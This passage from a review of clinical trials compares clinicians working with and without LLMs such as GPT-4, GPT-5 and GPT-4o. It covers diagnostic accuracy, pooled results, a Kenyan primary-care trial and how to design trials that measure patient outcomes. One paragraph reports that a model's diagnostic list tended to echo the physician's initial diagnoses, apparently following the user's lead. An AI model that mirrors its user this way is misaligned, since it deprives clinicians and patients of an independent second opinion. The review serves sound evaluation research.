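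The numbers are small, and the study did not control which answers seemed well supported. Some physicians may have rated a source as supportive because CORA's answer had already convinced them.

Trusting a well-supported answer was also reasonable on average. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters found a supporting source, and on 65.8% of the rest. The sources therefore helped physicians catch some errors but made the remaining errors more convincing.

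Similarly, *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which a deliberately biased AI system lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's output did not significantly reduce this drop.

### Why head-to-head scores do not predict the result

In a head-to-head study, researchers give the model the facts, and raters score its answer. In practice, the person using the model supplies the facts, judges the answer and acts on it. The model's advantage can shrink at each step, and ratings of the answer don't measure this. For example, when families rate an answer about dementia as useful, that does not show they would give the right medicine at the right time.

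The counts from the dermatology study allow a rough estimate of the accuracy lost in the judging step. When a physician's first answer differed from CORA's and one of the two was right, CORA was right 171 times and the physician 48 times. The table shows what different ways of using CORA would have achieved over all 736 decisions.

| How physicians used CORA | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
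| Not at all | 521 | 70.8% |
| As they actually did | 608 | 82.6% |
| Accepting every answer | 644 | 87.5% |
| Accepting its answer only when it was right | 692 | 94.0% |

For 94.0% of the decisions, at least one of the physician and CORA had the right answer. But the physicians could not reliably tell which one was right, so their final decisions were correct less often than CORA's own answers (87.5%).

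The physicians should not necessarily have accepted all of the model's advice. The table counts all errors equally, but a physician who overrules the model on one dangerous case may do more good than one who accepts its advice on several trivial ones. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether the user can give the model the facts it needs.

Similar results are common outside medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies. On average, though, people with AI did slightly worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, especially on decision-making tasks.

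### What the pooled studies show

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 that compared clinicians working with and without an LLM. Ten met their criteria, and each pooled result came from only two or three of them.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of adding an LLM | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 2 | 1.59 times as likely to be right | 0.08 to 32.74 times |
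| Scores for diagnosis and management | 2 | 4.9 points higher | 0.7 to 9.1 points |
| Time taken | 3 | 0.4 minutes longer | 4.2 minutes shorter to 5.0 longer |

The average gain in accuracy is 4.9 points and statistically significant, but its prediction interval runs from −32 to 41 points. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average effect, while a prediction interval estimates the range of effects that a new study in a different setting might find. A hospital that adopts an LLM is in the position of that new study. Its accuracy could rise or fall substantially, so the average is a poor guide to what it should expect.

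The LLMs also improved the quality of clinical notes, but about 26% to 36% of the notes contained factual errors. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always do better than the AI.

### Newer models and better-prepared users

Bean's participants and Goh's physicians used models that are now old, and Goh's physicians had no training in using theirs. The older models or the lack of training could explain the disappointing results, and later trials suggest that both matter.

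Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused Goh's cases, scoring method and model, GPT-4, but changed how the 70 participating physicians worked with it. Their version of GPT-4 gave its own assessment of the case, compared it with the physician's, and pointed out any disagreements. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's assessment first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% when they used only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%.

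The tool's design therefore probably explains part of Goh's result, since the model was nearly the same. But the 75% seems to come from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI second, so some of their seven-point gain could come from reconsidering the case. In about 8% of cases, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell after they saw the AI's assessment.

The order also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first and 3% of the time when the AI answered first. A second opinion is less useful if it repeats the first, and the model may have been following the user's lead, as with patients' questions.

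*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. The trial included 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists in France. Those who saw GPT-5's suggestions included the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those who didn't. GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time.

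Clinicians corrected only 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had suggested the right diagnosis. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. That looks much safer than the dermatology result, but it may understate the risk, because the 69 seem to include every answer that was right at first, and many of those clinicians may have seen a correct suggestion.

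| Trial | Model | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4, customized | 75% | 85% or 82% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout with search | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% (calculated) |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The trials used different cases and scoring methods, so the rows are not comparable. The clinicians in the two trials with the largest gains, on skin and kidney questions, had no other resources to consult, so a good reference book might have given them some of the same benefit.

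Training seems to help too. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, in which physicians took a course on using AI and then scored 71.4% with an LLM, against 42.6% without one. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes another trial in which physicians with similar training were still misled when the model was wrong.

That review also concludes that AI has not improved open-ended diagnostic reasoning, because it treats Goh's trial as the only randomized one. The kidney trial had appeared a month before the review's first search, so this conclusion was already out of date.

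There is less new evidence about patients. GPT-5.1 was one of the models whose conclusions changed with the wording of a question. A current model might ask better questions than the models in the Oxford trial did, but testing that would take another trial with members of the public.

### What a trial with patient outcomes needs to measure

All of these trials measured answers to written cases, whereas Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured what happened to real patients. They randomized 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and provide much of Kenya's primary care, at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Half had GPT-4o built into their record system. It checked what they entered and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice that they could ignore.

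The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the GPT-4o group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the other group.

After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with GPT-4o, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which had 329 patients in the GPT-4o group and 24 in the other.

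Independent physicians rated the records written with GPT-4o higher, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. But the clinical officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care did.

The clinical officers also often disregarded good advice. Reviewers rated the advice as safe or mostly safe in 91.8% of 1,000 cases with a red signal, but the officers followed it fully in only 19.5%. The reviewers considered the officers' response unjustified in 71.6%.

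The trial was large, but its main outcome, treatment failure, was rare. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. An 80% chance of detecting a smaller drop, from 2.0% to 1.5%, would take roughly 32,000 patients, by the usual formula and the researchers' own allowance for clustering. Hospitalizations and deaths were even rarer, and the researchers cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in them could take more than 100,000 patients.

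A narrower trial could be much smaller. If a problem affected 20% of patients, the trial would need roughly 2,700 patients to detect the same relative reduction, to 15%. After bariatric surgery, for example, researchers could count unplanned hospital visits, dehydration and missed vitamin supplements. They would need to follow patients for months rather than 14 days to detect the slower problems, and for years to compare choices of operation. For dementia, they could count medication errors and emergency admissions, and measure the strain on carers.

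Researchers should record what people do, not just what they intend to do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that experiments on whether people would follow a chatbot's advice or seek care relied largely on stated intentions. A trial for patients should therefore measure whether those with an emergency reached a hospital in time and whether others made unnecessary visits. The control group should be free to use whatever they normally would, including search engines.

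Trials again need a separate margin for harm. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4o had harmed anyone, but caution that their trial could not show that it was as safe as usual care. Researchers should also count how often a correct decision became wrong after bad advice.

Finally, they should save the conversations. If patients do no better, the conversations can show whether they left out a symptom, got poor advice from the model, or ignored good advice. Each problem needs a different solution, and outcome data alone cannot show which problems occurred.
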